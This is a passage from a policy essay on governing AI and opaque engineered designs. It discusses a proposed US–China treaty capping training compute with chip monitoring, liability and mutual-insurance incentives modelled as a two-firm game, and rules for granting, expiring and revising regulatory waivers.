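A stricter proposal, also from MIRI, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It outlines a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) anyone may use to train an AI model.

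| Size of training run | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as much computation as the upper limit would allow. To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors continuing physical access to them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also forbid some research on AI algorithms, since better algorithms can let a small training run produce a more capable model.

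The approach has some of the strengths of the tanker rules. AI chips are expensive physical objects, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and inspectors can count them. But it restricts the size of general-purpose models, not the designs they produce. A specialised generator for radio parts or pump housings may need far less computing than the lower threshold, and a genetic algorithm needs no training run. Monitoring chips could therefore help enforce an inspectability rule against the most powerful systems, but it would not cover many of the generators engineers use today.

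Either the United States or China could block such a treaty, and the proposal gives them the first two seats on its governing council. A formal treaty needs two thirds of the US Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators could stop it. Chip makers would lose sales, and intelligence agencies would worry about foreign inspectors in data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up the American lead, might leak sensitive information and lacks the necessary political support. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

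### Liability and mutual insurance

In principle, liability works without an inspector. Suppose that faults in unchecked designs also harm people outside the two firms, at an average cost of 15. If courts made the violator pay all of it, its expected accident loss would rise from 10 to 25. A lone violator would then earn 45, less than the 50 it gets by complying. A firm whose rival had stopped complying would earn 25 by doing the same and 30 by complying. Both firms would therefore comply. If *s* were 40, however, a lone violator would earn 65, and liability would no longer be enough.

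The calculation also assumes that the violator can pay. An average cost of 15 might come from a 1% chance of an accident that costs 1,500. A firm worth 500 could pay only a third of that, so its expected liability is 5, and dropping the restriction alone earns 55. Shipowners who put each vessel in a separate company deliberately limit their liability this way. Victims also have to prove that the design caused the harm, which may be impossible if nobody understands the design. A legislature could reverse the burden of proof, requiring a firm that can't explain its product to show that the product wasn't at fault.

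Compulsory insurance would solve the problem of firms that can't pay, but it needs inspection as much as a direct rule does. Unless insurers can tell which firms comply, they will charge compliant firms and violators the same, which removes the incentive to comply. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, which don't exist for a new kind of design.

In mutual insurance the firms own the insurer and share each other's losses, as American reactor owners do. If the two firms split the 15 equally, a lone violator pays 10 + 7.5 and earns 52.5, so violating is profitable again. But the complying firm loses 7.5 more than it would without sharing, which gives it a reason to report its rival or demand an inspection. A mutual insurer therefore strengthens a rule only if members can examine each other's designs and charge violators more or expel them. Nuclear operators accept that kind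 of peer review, but they don't compete with each other on reactor design. Chip makers would be reluctant to open their files to a rival.

Firms that expected to pay more would oppose wider liability, and they have won before. The European Commission proposed in 2022 to make it easier for victims of AI systems to prove causation, then announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Firms could block a mutual insurer by not joining, unless a government made membership a condition of selling the product. Competition authorities might also object, since rivals who meet to agree on which designs to sell can look like a cartel. Gan raises the same concern about the White House Accord, whose signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and argues that regulators should distinguish such standards from agreements on prices or output.

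### Rules for waivers and revisions

Even a well-enforced rule needs exceptions, because some of the designs it excludes will be safe and valuable. In the game, a free waiver for one firm reduces its rival's payoff by 20, which gives the rival a strong argument for its own waiver. Rules about how regulators grant exceptions can slow the spread of waivers.

Regulators could be required to publish the reasons and evidence for each waiver and allow time for objections before it takes effect. Boeing's anti-ice request went through a public process of this kind, but its 2022 waiver did not. Firms would object that publication exposes trade secrets. A regulator could answer this by publishing its reasoning, the predicted failures and the reviewers' names while keeping the drawings confidential.

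A waiver that expires after two years requires the firm to justify renewal with evidence from that period, whereas opponents of a permanent waiver have to persuade the regulator to withdraw it. But by the time the waiver expires, the firm may have sold thousands of products and trained its customers to use them, and refusal would be expensive for everyone. The waiver should therefore also limit the number of products, so that the regulator can still refuse to renew it. The firm's customers and employees are likely to oppose a refusal, as unions did when Boeing needed its crew-alerting waiver.

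Gradual relaxation is harder to control, because each revision may be reasonable on its own. A regulator could decide in advance what evidence would justify loosening the rule. For example, it might admit a new family of layouts once reviewers had shown that they could find at least 95% of deliberately planted faults. If they find all of 59 planted faults, the regulator can be 95% confident that they meet that standard, because reviewers who find 95% of faults on average would find all 59 less than 5% of the time. If they miss one, the same confidence requires finding 92 out of 93. Fixing the number of tests beforehand prevents anyone from stopping when the results look good. An independent laboratory funded by a levy on all the firms could run the tests, which would reduce reliance on evidence from the firms that want the change.

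The same plan could set conditions for tightening the rule, such as a certain number of accidents in which investigators could not explain how the product failed. Firms would probably accept criteria for loosening the rule but fight criteria for tightening it. Regulators might resist both, since criteria limit their discretion and may not cover an unforeseen danger.

None of these procedures can bind a legislature. Congress could require a separate recorded vote on every waiver, but it could repeal that requirement in the same bill that grants the next waiver.
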